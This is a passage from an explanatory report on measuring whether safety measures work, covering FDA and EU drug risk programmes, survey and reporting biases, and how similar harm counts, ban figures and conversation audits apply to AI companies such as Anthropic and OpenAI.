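The fentanyl manufacturers also ran a single programme for all their products, of which there were nine by the time of the Inspector General's review, and pooled the results. This saved work for companies and pharmacies. But when the first prescription analysis came in, the FDA could not tell whether one product was responsible for most of the patients without tolerance, and had to wait another year for separate figures. Every product turned out to have the problem. Separate figures can be too small to reveal a trend, however. For some products,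 the main surveillance system recorded only about seven cases of abuse a quarter. Evaluators therefore need pooled figures to study rare harms and separate figures to study common behaviour.

In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives. It announced new requirements in March 2019, seven years after the programme's launch. Doctors would have to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and a registry would follow every outpatient who received the drug.

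### Liver tests for bosentan

Bosentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs but can damage the liver. Doctors must order a liver test before the first prescription and every month during treatment. *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* (Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) checked compliance with this rule using the insurance claims of 742 people who started the drug between 2001 and 2013.

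About 70% of the patients had a claim for a liver test in the 90 days before they first received bosentan. For refills, the researchers looked back up to 40 days. Among patients who received at least 12 supplies, between 53% and 64% had a test before any given supply. For 29% of all patients, a test preceded fewer than half of their supplies. The tests were already compulsory before the REMS law. A letter reminding doctors of them in 2006 made no visible difference to testing.

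These figures probably understate how often patients had tests, because a free test from a clinic or the manufacturer leaves no insurance claim. Hospitals often bill for a whole stay without listing each test, so the researchers assumed that any stay of two days or more included one. In a second insurance database, counting hospital stays as tests raised the share of patients who complied from 50% to 62%. Even so, unrecorded tests would have to be very common to bring compliance close to 100%.

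Claims are still a better check than a form on which the doctor promises to order the tests, because the laboratory has its own reason to send a bill. But claims don't show whether the doctor read the result or stopped the drug when the result was bad. Blanchette and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they could not say how many tests the programme added to those that lung and heart specialists would have ordered anyway. Only three of the 742 patients had a recorded diagnosis of acute liver failure during treatment, far too few to show whether testing prevented any cases.

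### Long-acting opioids and a trend that was already falling

Long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone and fentanyl skin patches, are much more widely used than fast-acting fentanyl. In 2012 the FDA approved a programme for them to reduce addiction, overdose and death while keeping the drugs available to patients in pain. By 2017 it covered 67 products from 33 manufacturers. The manufacturers had to pay for training courses on safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take them.

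Most didn't. The Inspector General compared the numbers trained with the FDA's targets.

| Time since courses began | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
| 3 years | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| 4 years | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

An estimated 320,000 people prescribed a long-acting opioid in the year before the FDA set these targets, so after four years the courses had reached about 28% of them. The manufacturers explained that doctors could choose from many other opioid courses and couldn't tell which ones belonged to the programme. Some of the uncounted doctors had therefore probably learned similar material elsewhere. If so, the shortfall was less alarming for patients, but the programme's own courses also added less.

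In 2015 the manufacturers reported that both opioid prescribing and serious harm had decreased. The FDA had a baseline for these measures, unlike for fentanyl switching, and found that both had been falling since before the programme started. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have made an existing trend look like an effect of the programme.

Even with a baseline, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the opioid courses for doctors from other changes over the same years. Health authorities issued new standards for opioid prescribing, and doctors made more use of state databases that record patients' prescriptions. Some manufacturers were also marketing opioids deceptively, which may have counteracted some of what the courses taught. These influences affected the same doctors and patients as the programme, which applied to the whole country at once and so left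 no unaffected group for comparison. The FDA could have created a comparison group by choosing at random which regions got the courses first. An effect is also easier to isolate when a single safety requirement changes on a known date, as happened with clozapine, an antipsychotic drug.

The FDA then lost about two years because its comments on one annual assessment came too late for the manufacturers to use in the next. It took more than a year to tell them that their 2015 analysis was inadequate and that they needed other data. Their next report arrived five weeks later, in September 2016, with the same flaws. The FDA had not finished reviewing that report when the next one arrived, so it held back its comments and sent them with its review of the later report. The manufacturers therefore could not correct the 2016 mistakes until their sixth-year report.

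In 2018 the FDA changed the programme's goal from reducing addiction, overdose and death to educating prescribers and other health workers and informing patients about their part in treatment. It also extended the programme to short-acting opioids. The training stayed voluntary, although the agency's advisers had voted almost unanimously in 2016 to make it compulsory. The FDA argued that compulsory training would need a system as restrictive as the one for fast-acting fentanyl but far larger, and could prevent patients from getting pain relief.

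The new goal is easier to measure, but the Inspector General objected that educating doctors does not necessarily reduce misuse. The FDA had moved the goal from impact, the last step in its own logic model, to an earlier step. It could have kept fewer overdoses as the goal and used training as an indicator, while admitting that it didn't yet know how to measure the programme's contribution.

### Poor data and ineffective programmes

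The Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS* reported that FDA reviewers saw little evidence that the programme for long-acting opioids had changed safety outcomes, but said the data did not show it to be ineffective. Psychiatric News (2019) reported that outside researchers who studied the FDA's documents also found it unclear whether the programme was working. Uncertain effectiveness can be misreported as ineffectiveness. The Inspector General's 2020 report has "Uncertain Effectiveness" in its title, but Schneider (2020) covered it for a trade publication under the headline *FDA REMS program ineffective at curbing opioid misuse*.

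The FDA's position is correct, because a failure to find an effect counts against a programme only if the evaluation would probably have detected one. Suppose the 28% of doctors who took the courses treated 28% of the patients, and the courses prevented 10% of the overdoses among those patients. The programme would then have prevented 2.8% of all overdoses (0.28 × 0.10). Opioid prescribing in the US fell by 34% between 2012 and 2018, for many reasons. Nobody could have detected an effect of 2.8% amid changes of that size with the data the manufacturers supplied.

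Even if the courses had prevented half of the overdoses among those patients, which is more than anyone should expect from a voluntary course, total overdoses would have fallen by only 14%. The programme's letters to doctors and leaflets for patients could have added to the effect. But low attendance is a good reason to doubt that the programme had a large effect, even though the overdose data could not show whether it did.

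The FDA had enough evidence to conclude that the programme for fast-acting fentanyl was missing its goals, but this does not mean the programme had no effect. The goal was that only opioid-tolerant patients should get the drug. A programme that cut the share of new patients without tolerance from 30% to 20% would miss that goal but still spare one new patient in ten a serious danger. Judging by the Medicare data, the fentanyl programme probably achieved a partial reduction of this kind.

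## What European effectiveness studies have shown

Surveys of doctors made the American fentanyl programme look better than prescription records did. European regulators also rely mostly on surveys to decide whether a measure worked. In about half of the studies they assessed between 2016 and 2021, they concluded that the measure had worked. Most of the studies looked at health professionals' knowledge and behaviour, often as reported by the professionals themselves, so a favourable conclusion seldom shows that fewer patients came to harm.

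### How Europe evaluates a measure

In the European Union, as in the United States, the company that sells a drug usually evaluates its own safety measures. Regulators call this a post-authorisation safety study because the drug is already on the market. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a drug safety committee, PRAC, that can recommend such a study and assesses the company's plan and results. National authorities approve the letters and leaflets for their own countries and can adapt them, so doctors in France and Sweden may receive different versions of the same measure.

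The EMA's 2024 guideline follows a measure through four steps.

| Step | What an evaluator can measure | Why the next step may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dissemination | Share of doctors or patients who received the material | They didn't read it |
| Knowledge | Share who know the risk and what to do about it | They disagree with the advice, or have no other treatment to offer |
| Behaviour | Share of patients who have the recommended test, or who get the drug despite a reason not to | The test or restriction doesn't prevent the injury |
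| Health outcomes | Rate of the injury, or of pregnancies during treatment | (Last step, but other events can also change the rate) |

The EMA places attitude between knowledge and behaviour. Attitude here means whether people are ready to act on what they know, and many of the American fentanyl prescribers were not.

The company should set its threshold for success before the study starts. If the result falls short, the EMA may want to know why, and it suggests interviews and similar research to find out. It recommends a first evaluation within one to two years of the measure's adoption and a full one within four years. In practice, studies often take longer. In *Duration of Time Intervals for Risk Minimization Measure Effectiveness Studies*, Essink, Zomerdijk and colleagues (2025) found a median of 52 months between the regulator's request and the committee's conclusion across 98 studies.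 The median time from the request to the start of the study was 21 months.

### What the verdicts rest on

*Review of Studies Evaluating Effectiveness of Risk Minimization Measures* (Grupstra, Goedecke and colleagues, 2023) covers 93 studies that PRAC assessed between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 77.4% had a cross-sectional design, which means the data came from a single point in time. Nearly 40% of the studies led to no conclusion about whether the measure worked. Of the rest, 82.1% led to a favourable conclusion.

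These percentages correspond to 46 favourable verdicts, ten unfavourable ones and 37 inconclusive studies. The success rate is therefore 82% without the inconclusive studies and about 49% with them (46 ÷ 93). The share of measures that work may differ from both figures. Even if every verdict was correct, the share of the 93 studies that concerned effective measures could be anywhere from 49% (if none of the inconclusive studies did) to 89% (if all of them did).

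The verdicts on whether the measures were effective may be wrong, or may not mean much. In 62.4% of the studies, the researchers set out to measure health professionals' awareness, knowledge and behaviour. About two-thirds of the studies relied only on newly collected data, and a quarter only on existing sources such as medical records. The review's protocol, *Review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Gardarsdottir, Scheffers and colleagues, 2019), allowed the verdict to come from the company or from PRAC, and to rest on a description of the findings instead of a numerical threshold. A study could therefore count as showing an "effective" measure because most doctors answered its questions correctly.

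The same group tried to find out why so many studies are inconclusive. *Limitations Reported in Evaluating Effectiveness of Risk Minimization Measures in the EU* (Grupstra, Goedecke and Gardarsdottir, 2024) covers 64 studies, of which 25 were inconclusive. Assessors often reported unrepresentative samples and unreliable answers in surveys. But missing or misclassified data in existing records were more common in inconclusive studies than in conclusive ones. Regulators may be more willing to draw a conclusion from an imperfect survey than from an imperfect database. That would be unfortunate, because a database usually records what happened to patients more directly.

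It is also usually harder for a company to get patient records than to send doctors an online questionnaire. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of an antibiotic that had to leave out Spain because researchers needed consent from every patient whose records they wanted, including patients who had died.

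Vora and colleagues found 19 studies with available results in the EU's public register, 11 of them surveys. Only two of the surveys had a pass mark that their researchers had set in advance, which was 80% correct answers in both. For one of these, the company and the EMA recognised that the figure was subjective. In the other nine surveys, a simple majority of correct answers was enough. The surveys produced 19 separate results, of which Vora and colleagues classed 13 as successful and six as inconclusive. Their "inconclusive" category included results below the threshold, so no result could count as a failure.

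A knowledge survey could be a cheap substitute for data on harm if doctors who know more also harm fewer patients, but few evaluators have checked whether they do. *Risk Minimisation Evaluation with Process Indicators and Behavioural or Health Outcomes* (2020) covered 102 European evaluations, of which only 18 measured both the programme's delivery (including knowledge) and its effects on behaviour or health. Only three had results from an analysis of whether the two were associated. In one of the three, bad outcomes were somewhat rarer where delivery was better, but the trend was not statistically significant. There is therefore hardly any evidence for using knowledge as a surrogate outcome, although three analyses are too few to show that it makes no difference.

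Across the surveys in the review, a median of 77% of health professionals and 47% of patients knew the relevant facts, but a median of 69% of patients reported the right behaviour. Some patients were probably following their doctor's instructions without knowing the reason, and others may have given the answer they thought they should.

### How a survey arrives at its score

To survey doctors, a company needs a list of people to invite, known as a sampling frame. In four of the surveys that Vora and colleagues reviewed, the company invited the doctors to whom it had sent the safety material. This is convenient, but a doctor missing from that list received neither the material nor the survey, so the company would not discover the omission. Patients are harder to find, so companies often ask doctors to recruit them, and a doctor may well pick the patients he has counselled most carefully.

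The European Medicines Agency acknowledges in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) that response rates in health surveys are generally low, and suggests that companies may have to keep inviting people until they reach the planned number. Inviting more people makes the sample big enough but doesn't make it representative. Responses can also come disproportionately from one country. In a ten-country survey about voriconazole, an antifungal drug, 191 of the 332 participants were Spanish and two were Austrian, so a pooled score would mostly reflect the Spanish responses.

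The way questions are asked can also inflate scores. The EMA warns against asking "do you know that product X is contraindicated for disease Y?", since the question contains the answer. Even with neutral wording, guessing raises scores. Suppose 60% of doctors know the answer to a true-or-false question and the other 40% guess. Half of the guessers will be right, so the score will be 80%, which is enough to reach the usual pass mark. With four options, the same doctors would score 70% and fail.

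Questions about behaviour are even less reliable, because people forget what they did or describe what they ought to have done. Quetiapine, an antipsychotic, can cause weight gain and raise blood sugar, so doctors should monitor their patients' metabolism. Vora and colleagues list a survey of 800 physicians in eight countries whose answers about monitoring counted as a success. A separate study of medical records was successful for Britain but inconclusive for Germany, although the survey included both countries. The two studies covered different doctors at different times, so they don't prove that anyone exaggerated. But someone who saw only the survey would have concluded that doctors were monitoring their patients as they should.

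The last step is to compare the score with the pass mark. A pass mark of 80% has no special significance. If 1,000 doctors each treat five women with a drug that causes birth defects, a score of 80% means 1,000 women are treated by doctors who answered incorrectly. The same score might be acceptable if the risk were a mild rash. The EMA lists factors to consider when setting a threshold, including the seriousness of the risk, the number of people exposed and whether other treatments exist. Without a baseline, a pass also can't show that anyone learned from the material.

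### A passing score with unsafe practice

In this invented example, a survey gives the wrong impression even though all the doctors answer honestly. A drug can harm a foetus, so doctors must order a pregnancy test before prescribing it. The company sends material to all 10,000 prescribers, but only 2,000 read it, and those who do are more likely to answer the survey.

| | Read the material | Didn't read it | Total |
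|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Prescribers who answer the survey | 400 (20%) | 200 (2.5%) | 600 (6%) |
| Survey respondents who know the rule | 380 (95%) | 110 (55%) | 490 (82%) |
| All prescribers who know the rule | 1,900 (95%) | 4,400 (55%) | 6,300 (63%) |

The company reports a score of 82% and passes, but only 63% of prescribers know the rule. If those who know it always order the test and the others never do, 37% of doctors are prescribing the drug without the test. In practice, some doctors who know the rule will also ignore it, which raises that share.

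The survey's margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which makes the 82% look precise. If the company invited more doctors from the same population, it would still get 82%, and the smaller margin would only make that figure look more precise.

If the company knew that only a fifth of all prescribers had read the material, it could get the correct figure by giving the non-readers' answers more weight (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%). But it usually knows only details such as a doctor's specialty and country, and it cannot correct for conscientiousness because it cannot observe it. The EMA therefore wants companies to record how many people did not respond and what is known about them.

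### Valproate

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and in some countries doctors also prescribe it to prevent migraine. About 10% of children exposed to it in the womb have malformations, and 30% to 40% have delays in early development. Regulators have not banned it outright because no other drug works for some women with epilepsy.

In 2014 PRAC recommended that girls and women who could become pregnant should get valproate for epilepsy or bipolar disorder only if other treatments had failed or they couldn't tolerate them. It also recommended that they use effective contraception and that an experienced doctor supervise the treatment. The companies selling valproate sent doctors a warning letter and a guide, and supplied a booklet for patients and a form on which patients acknowledged the risk.

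The companies then had to evaluate the measures in two ways. Toussi, Bardoulat and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*, surveyed prescribers in five countries in 2016 to find out what they knew. Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*, used medical records from the same countries to see what doctors had prescribed. Their main test was whether more of the female patients starting valproate had first tried another drug. They also counted prescriptions and "exposed" pregnancies, during which the woman had a valproate prescription.

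| Country | Share starting valproate after another drug | Prescriptions to women aged 13 to 49 | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 48.7% → 40.6% | Down 39% | Too few recorded |
| Germany | Little change | Down 25% to 30% | No usable data |
| Spain | Little change | Down 5% in primary care | Incomplete data |
| Sweden | 81.1% → 84.5% | Down 8% | 9.5 → 8.0 |
| United Kingdom | 66.4% → 72.4% | Down 42% | 16.9 → 10.9 |

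On the main test, Toussi and colleagues concluded that the measures had limited effectiveness. France even seemed to get worse, because first-choice starts made up a larger share of all valproate starts after the measures. But this share, like the rate of fentanyl abuse per prescription, can rise while the danger falls. The French figures work out at about 24 first-choice starts a month before the measures and 20 afterwards, while starts after another drug fell more steeply, from about 22 a month to 14. Unless the French database lost many practices in between, fewer patients were starting on valproate as their first treatment. The French data also came only from general practitioners, so a patient who had tried another drug under a specialist could appear to have tried nothing.

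The pregnancy figures are closer to the harm that the measures were meant to prevent. The British rate fell by 36%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The Swedish rate fell by 16%, but there were so few pregnancies that the drop could easily be due to chance. Both rates cover only women taking valproate, so they leave out the benefit of fewer women taking it. Sweden's registers cover the whole country, so they also show the total number of exposed pregnancies, which fell from about five a month to a little over three.

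It is less clear that the 2014 measures caused the improvement. Toussi and colleagues compared averages for two periods, without a control group or an estimate of the earlier trend. Use of valproate may already have been declining as doctors learned of the risk from journals or the news. *Valproate utilisation trends among women of childbearing potential in Ireland* (Hughes, Buckley and colleagues, 2022) used a time series of monthly pharmacy claims, which can account for an earlier trend. The total number of recorded pregnancies among the British women also fell by 34%, nearly as much as the number of exposed pregnancies. This could be because the advice on contraception worked or because the database simply captured fewer pregnancies.

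Regulators acted before the final results were available. According to *Latest clinical recommendations on valproate use for migraine prophylaxis in women*, an overview from the EMA and the European Headache Federation, the companies' preliminary data suggested that prescribing had changed, while the survey showed that doctors' knowledge and behaviour could still improve. Regulators also had national studies and evidence from patients' organisations. *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines in Women* reports that PRAC's review in 2018 found that many patients were still poorly informed about the risk. That year the EMA introduced a pregnancy prevention programme, under which women who could become pregnant could take valproate only if they used effective contraception and had a yearly review by a specialist.

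This decision was sensible, although the evidence was incomplete. A British database covering about 8% of the population still contained 85 exposed pregnancies in the three years after the first measures. That was enough to conclude that too many remained, even without an exact count of how many the 2014 measures had prevented.

Evaluators of the stricter programme have again relied partly on surveys. *The Awareness and Adherence of the Valproate Pregnancy Prevention Program* (Oliveri, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 90 prescribers and 103 patients in Denmark, who were questioned as part of a survey that the EMA had initiated in several countries. Of these, 95% of the prescribers and 82% of the patients knew that valproate could harm a foetus. The prescribers' score is excellent, but many must have known of the danger before 2018. The patients' score is more worrying,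 because nearly one in five did not know about the main danger of a drug they were taking, and those who did not respond to the survey may have known even less.

### Asking AI users about a usage policy

An AI company could run the same kind of survey about its usage policy. Suppose the policy requires developers who build medical chatbots to tell patients that they are talking to an AI. The company could ask these developers whether they know of the rule and how they interpret it. If many misunderstand it, the company should rewrite it, and could then ask a similar group the same questions to see whether the new wording is clearer. It could also ask honest users which rules obstruct their work, which is hard to learn from counting refusals.

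The survey could not measure how much misuse the policy prevents. Fraudsters already know that fraud is against the rules, so users could score perfectly on the survey even if the policy prevented no fraud. A knowledge survey is more useful for accidental breaches, such as omitting a notice from a medical chatbot.

For such breaches, the AI company has an advantage over a drug company because it can often check the answers. Suppose 5% of developers respond to the survey, and 90% of those respondents say they display the notice. The company could open a sample of the chatbots, including some from developers who did not respond. If it found the notice on 85% of the respondents' products but only 50% of the others, the overall rate of compliance would be about 52% (0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 50%). The survey result would be 38 percentage points too high. About 33 of those points would come from respondents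 complying more often than other developers, and 5 from respondents wrongly claiming to display the notice.

These checks work less well for conduct people want to hide. Few users will admit to breaking the rules when the company can close their accounts. They might be more candid in an anonymous survey, but then the company could not compare their answers with what they did.

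## Counting harms from reports, registries and usage logs

An evaluator who doesn't trust survey answers can try to count harms directly. But the number recorded depends on both how many harms occur and how hard people look for them, and a safeguard often changes both.

### What a harm rate needs

A harm rate is the number of cases divided by the amount of exposure, such as eight pregnancies per 1,000 years of treatment. To calculate one, an evaluator needs a case definition (a written rule for what counts), a numerator (the cases recorded) and a denominator (the people, years of use or conversations in which a case could have occurred). To compare two periods, the evaluator also needs stable detection, meaning that the same share of true cases is recorded in both.

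Recorded cases = exposure × true rate × share recorded

A safeguard should lower the true rate of harm, but the evaluator sees only recorded cases. If recorded frauds double, the model may have twice as many users, the users may be twice as likely to commit fraud, or the company may be detecting twice the share of frauds.

A harm goes uncounted if nobody looks for it. OpenAI's investigators at first searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations its users were having.

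### Who records drug harms

Drug researchers can use several kinds of record, and the European Medicines Agency describes the gaps in each.

| Source | What it records | What it misses | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Reactions that someone suspects a drug caused | Reactions that nobody recognises or reports | No precise figure |
| Patient registries | Treatment and health, sometimes also smoking or weight | Patients who don't enrol, and details that clinics leave blank | Enrolled patients |
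| Medical records | Diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results | Whether the patient took the drug; outcomes that doctors code inconsistently | Patients of the participating clinics |
| Insurance claims | Drugs dispensed and services billed | Test results, self-medication and anything the insurer doesn't pay for | Insured patients |
| Linked records | The same patient's data from two or more sources | Anything missing from all the sources; privacy law may also restrict the linking | Patients whose records can be matched |

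A known denominator helps a great deal, but the rate can still be wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients join a voluntary registry, and careful patients are more likely to join. If 1% of those enrolled and 4% of the others are injured, the registry's rate is 1% but the true rate is 2.2%. If a safety programme then makes enrolment compulsory, the recorded rate will more than double, even though injuries haven't increased.

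Insurance claims have a similar weakness when an insurer changes what it covers. If it stops paying for a blood test, the test disappears from the claims even if doctors still order it. Linking the claims to laboratory records would show whether the testing had continued.

### Why report trends are not proof

Of these sources, voluntary reports cost the least to collect and are the hardest to interpret. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept a comparison of report trends between a drug and its alternatives as adequate proof that a safety measure worked.

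People report only some of the drug reactions they see. Under-reporting would matter less if the share reported stayed constant, but a safeguard can change that share. A letter warning doctors about liver damage may prevent some injuries and also prompt doctors to report more of the rest.

| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| True injuries | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% |
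| Reports | 100 | 120 |

The letter has prevented a fifth of the injuries, but reports have risen by a fifth, so an effective measure looks harmful. Even if the share reported had risen only to 12.5%, there would still have been 100 reports, and the count would not have shown the improvement. Comparing the drug with an alternative doesn't solve the problem, because the letter makes doctors more alert to only one of the drugs.

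Reports also often decline as interest in a well-known reaction fades, a pattern called the Weber effect. If true injuries stay at 1,000 a year while the share reported drops from 15% to 10%, reports fall from 150 to 100, and a safety measure that had no effect would seem to have prevented a third of the injuries.

The last reason is unknown exposure. A count of 120 reports amounts to 12 per 1,000 patients if 10,000 people take the drug, but 8 per 1,000 if 15,000 do. The agency warns that precise data on how many people take a drug are often lacking.

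Reports are still useful, though in general they are better evidence that a safeguard has failed than that it has worked. This is true for AI as well as for drugs. If doctors keep reporting birth defects after a pregnancy prevention programme begins, their reports support other evidence that the programme may not be working. Reports can also show how medication errors happen. Where better studies are impossible, a company may agree with the regulator to monitor report rates over time.

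### AI incident databases and compulsory reports

The closest AI counterpart to voluntary reporting is the public incident database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that classifies news articles. One entry, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and covers eight lawsuits alleging that a chatbot contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The number of entries can therefore differ from the number of victims, and some entries rest on allegations.

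The database relies on journalists, who choose what is newsworthy. They may not cover a fraud that resembles many earlier ones, while a lawsuit may prompt them to look for similar cases. The database also doesn't record how many people used the product without harm, so there is no denominator for calculating a rate. It can help an evaluator discover a kind of harm, but it can't show whether that harm is becoming more common.

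Where the law requires companies to report harms, the counts depend on what those companies observe. AI developers and providers in the United States must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the authorities' designated hotline. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the center's totals for reports of AI-generated material related to child exploitation as more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. The rise could reflect more abuse, but also more companies scanning their systems or scanning them more thoroughly.

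Anthropic's reports to the hotline show how much a change in detection can complicate comparisons over time. The company reported 421 pieces of content for the second half of 2024, according to *Platform Security* (2025), and 613 for the next six months, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). In both periods it looked only for known images, by comparing uploads with their digital fingerprints. It then added classifiers that can recognise new material, and the total rose to 5,005, according to the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

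In the first half of 2026 the total was 15,079, but Anthropic had switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. The July edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) attributes 12,614 of them to fingerprint matching and 2,018 to the classifier for new material, so the classifier can't account for most of the latest rise. Anthropic may have had more users, scanned more of their uploads or received a longer list of fingerprints. Anthropic gave no denominator that would help decide between these explanations.

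An evaluator normally tests a detector on material whose status is known. Kale and colleagues point out that this is largely impossible here, because US law forbids researchers from generating such images or keeping them in a test set. So outsiders can't easily estimate what share of the harm companies find, even when companies are required to report it.

Surveys of victims don't rely on the companies' detectors. Kale and colleagues cite one by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, in which one in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. This is a rate, with teenagers as the denominator, and researchers could track it over time by repeating the survey with the same questions. The results could show whether all safeguards and other influences together were reducing harm, but not what one company's safeguard contributed, because victims usually can't say which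 company's model produced the image.

### Threat reports and banned accounts

AI companies also publish threat reports, in which their investigators describe people they have caught misusing a model. These reports can be detailed and useful to other investigators, but nobody can calculate a rate from them because the company's investigators choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

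Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in that report involved the Fable or Mythos-class models. This doesn't show that the classifiers on Fable 5 prevented misuse. Fable 5 went on general sale only in June, so misusers had much less time with it than with older models. The investigators may also have missed cases or left them out. Without knowing how much people used each model, a reader can't tell how many cases to expect.

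Selection also affects reports with larger samples. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to classify their techniques, so the sample may overrepresent careless attackers, who leave more evidence to classify. The sample is also very small compared with the 2.1 million accounts that Anthropic banned for all reasons in 2025.

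OpenAI's totals have no denominator either. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, but a network could have three members or 300. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that misusers may use several companies' models, so adding up the companies' totals could count the same group twice.

Ban counts cover far more cases but give no details about them. Anthropic's series begins six months before the sixteenfold rise discussed earlier, and the appeals figures help a little to interpret it.

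| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 before they rose, but this doesn't show that misuse fell by as much. In the latest period, people appealed about the same share of bans as before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. This suggests that a broader search was catching more innocent users, although Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeal. Either way, changes in enforcement could explain part of the rise in bans.

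Resellers can also inflate the count of banned accounts. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account it bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. Banning them all would add more than 20,000 to the count, and if the reseller replaced them, banning the replacements could add as many again the next month. The less effective the bans were at keeping the reseller out, the higher the count would be.

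One published figure for rule-breaking has a denominator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of harm, because one large customer who resells access without permission could provide more of it than thousands of fraudsters on cheap subscriptions.

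### OpenAI's measurement of real conversations

A company can estimate a rate directly by examining its production traffic, the conversations people have with the released product. It knows the total number of conversations, so it has a denominator. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about an update to the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT.

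With help from clinicians, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing signs of distress and good and bad responses to them. It then estimated how often conversations showed these signs and how often the model's responses fell short of the guides. Besides real traffic, it used two sets of deliberately difficult conversations. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses from one set, and an automated system scored the responses from the other.

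| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in inadequate responses, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Good responses in automated test, before → after | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% | 50% → 97% |

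Even a small percentage of a very large user base can be many people. Gizmodo calculated from OpenAI's user numbers that about 1.2 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

All three methods showed an improvement, but its size varied. For psychosis and mania, inadequate responses fell by 65% in real traffic and by 39% in the clinicians' ratings, while failures in the automated test fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, whereas the real-traffic figures compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The test conversations were also harder than ordinary ones, so none of the three results can be used to confirm the exact size of another.

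OpenAI published only the relative reduction in inadequate responses for real traffic, without the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% of responses, or from 1% to 0.35%. Among a million sensitive messages, the first drop would remove 65,000 inadequate responses and the second 6,500.

The estimates of how many people show signs of distress are even less certain, because the signs are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are about suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 900 conversations correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so the apparent rate is 0.59% when the true rate is 0.1%. If engineers then reduce the rate of wrong flags from 0.5% to 0.3%, the flagged total falls by a third, although users' behavior hasn't changed.

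An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives the right answer of 0.1%. But if the evaluator thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.55% when it is actually 0.5%, the estimate drops to about 0.04%. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but its announcement didn't include either error rate. It also warned that later figures might not be comparable because its methods were still changing.

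Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was undesirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If each had labelled a random half of the responses undesirable, they would have agreed in 50% of cases by chance. Because of this disagreement, another group of clinicians might have measured an improvement of a different size. The improvement could still be real, since the clinicians may have disagreed equally about the old and new responses.

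### Fewer bad responses and less harm

The fall in inadequate responses is a surrogate outcome. OpenAI counted every response that didn't fully meet its standards, so a minor omission could count the same as dangerous advice. The update may have prevented little harm if it mostly corrected minor omissions, or more than 65% of the harm that bad responses cause if it eliminated the few most dangerous ones. Some users may also have ignored the bad advice, or found it elsewhere once ChatGPT stopped giving it.

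OpenAI couldn't observe what happened to these people after they closed the conversation. The same limit applies to violence. The Decoder reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police about a user who had described gun violence in June 2025. Managers decided against it, and months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting. OpenAI had a warning sign in its usage logs but couldn't tell from them whether harm would follow. To study that across many users, researchers would need something like linked medical records, but connecting private conversations to hospital or police files would raise privacy problems.

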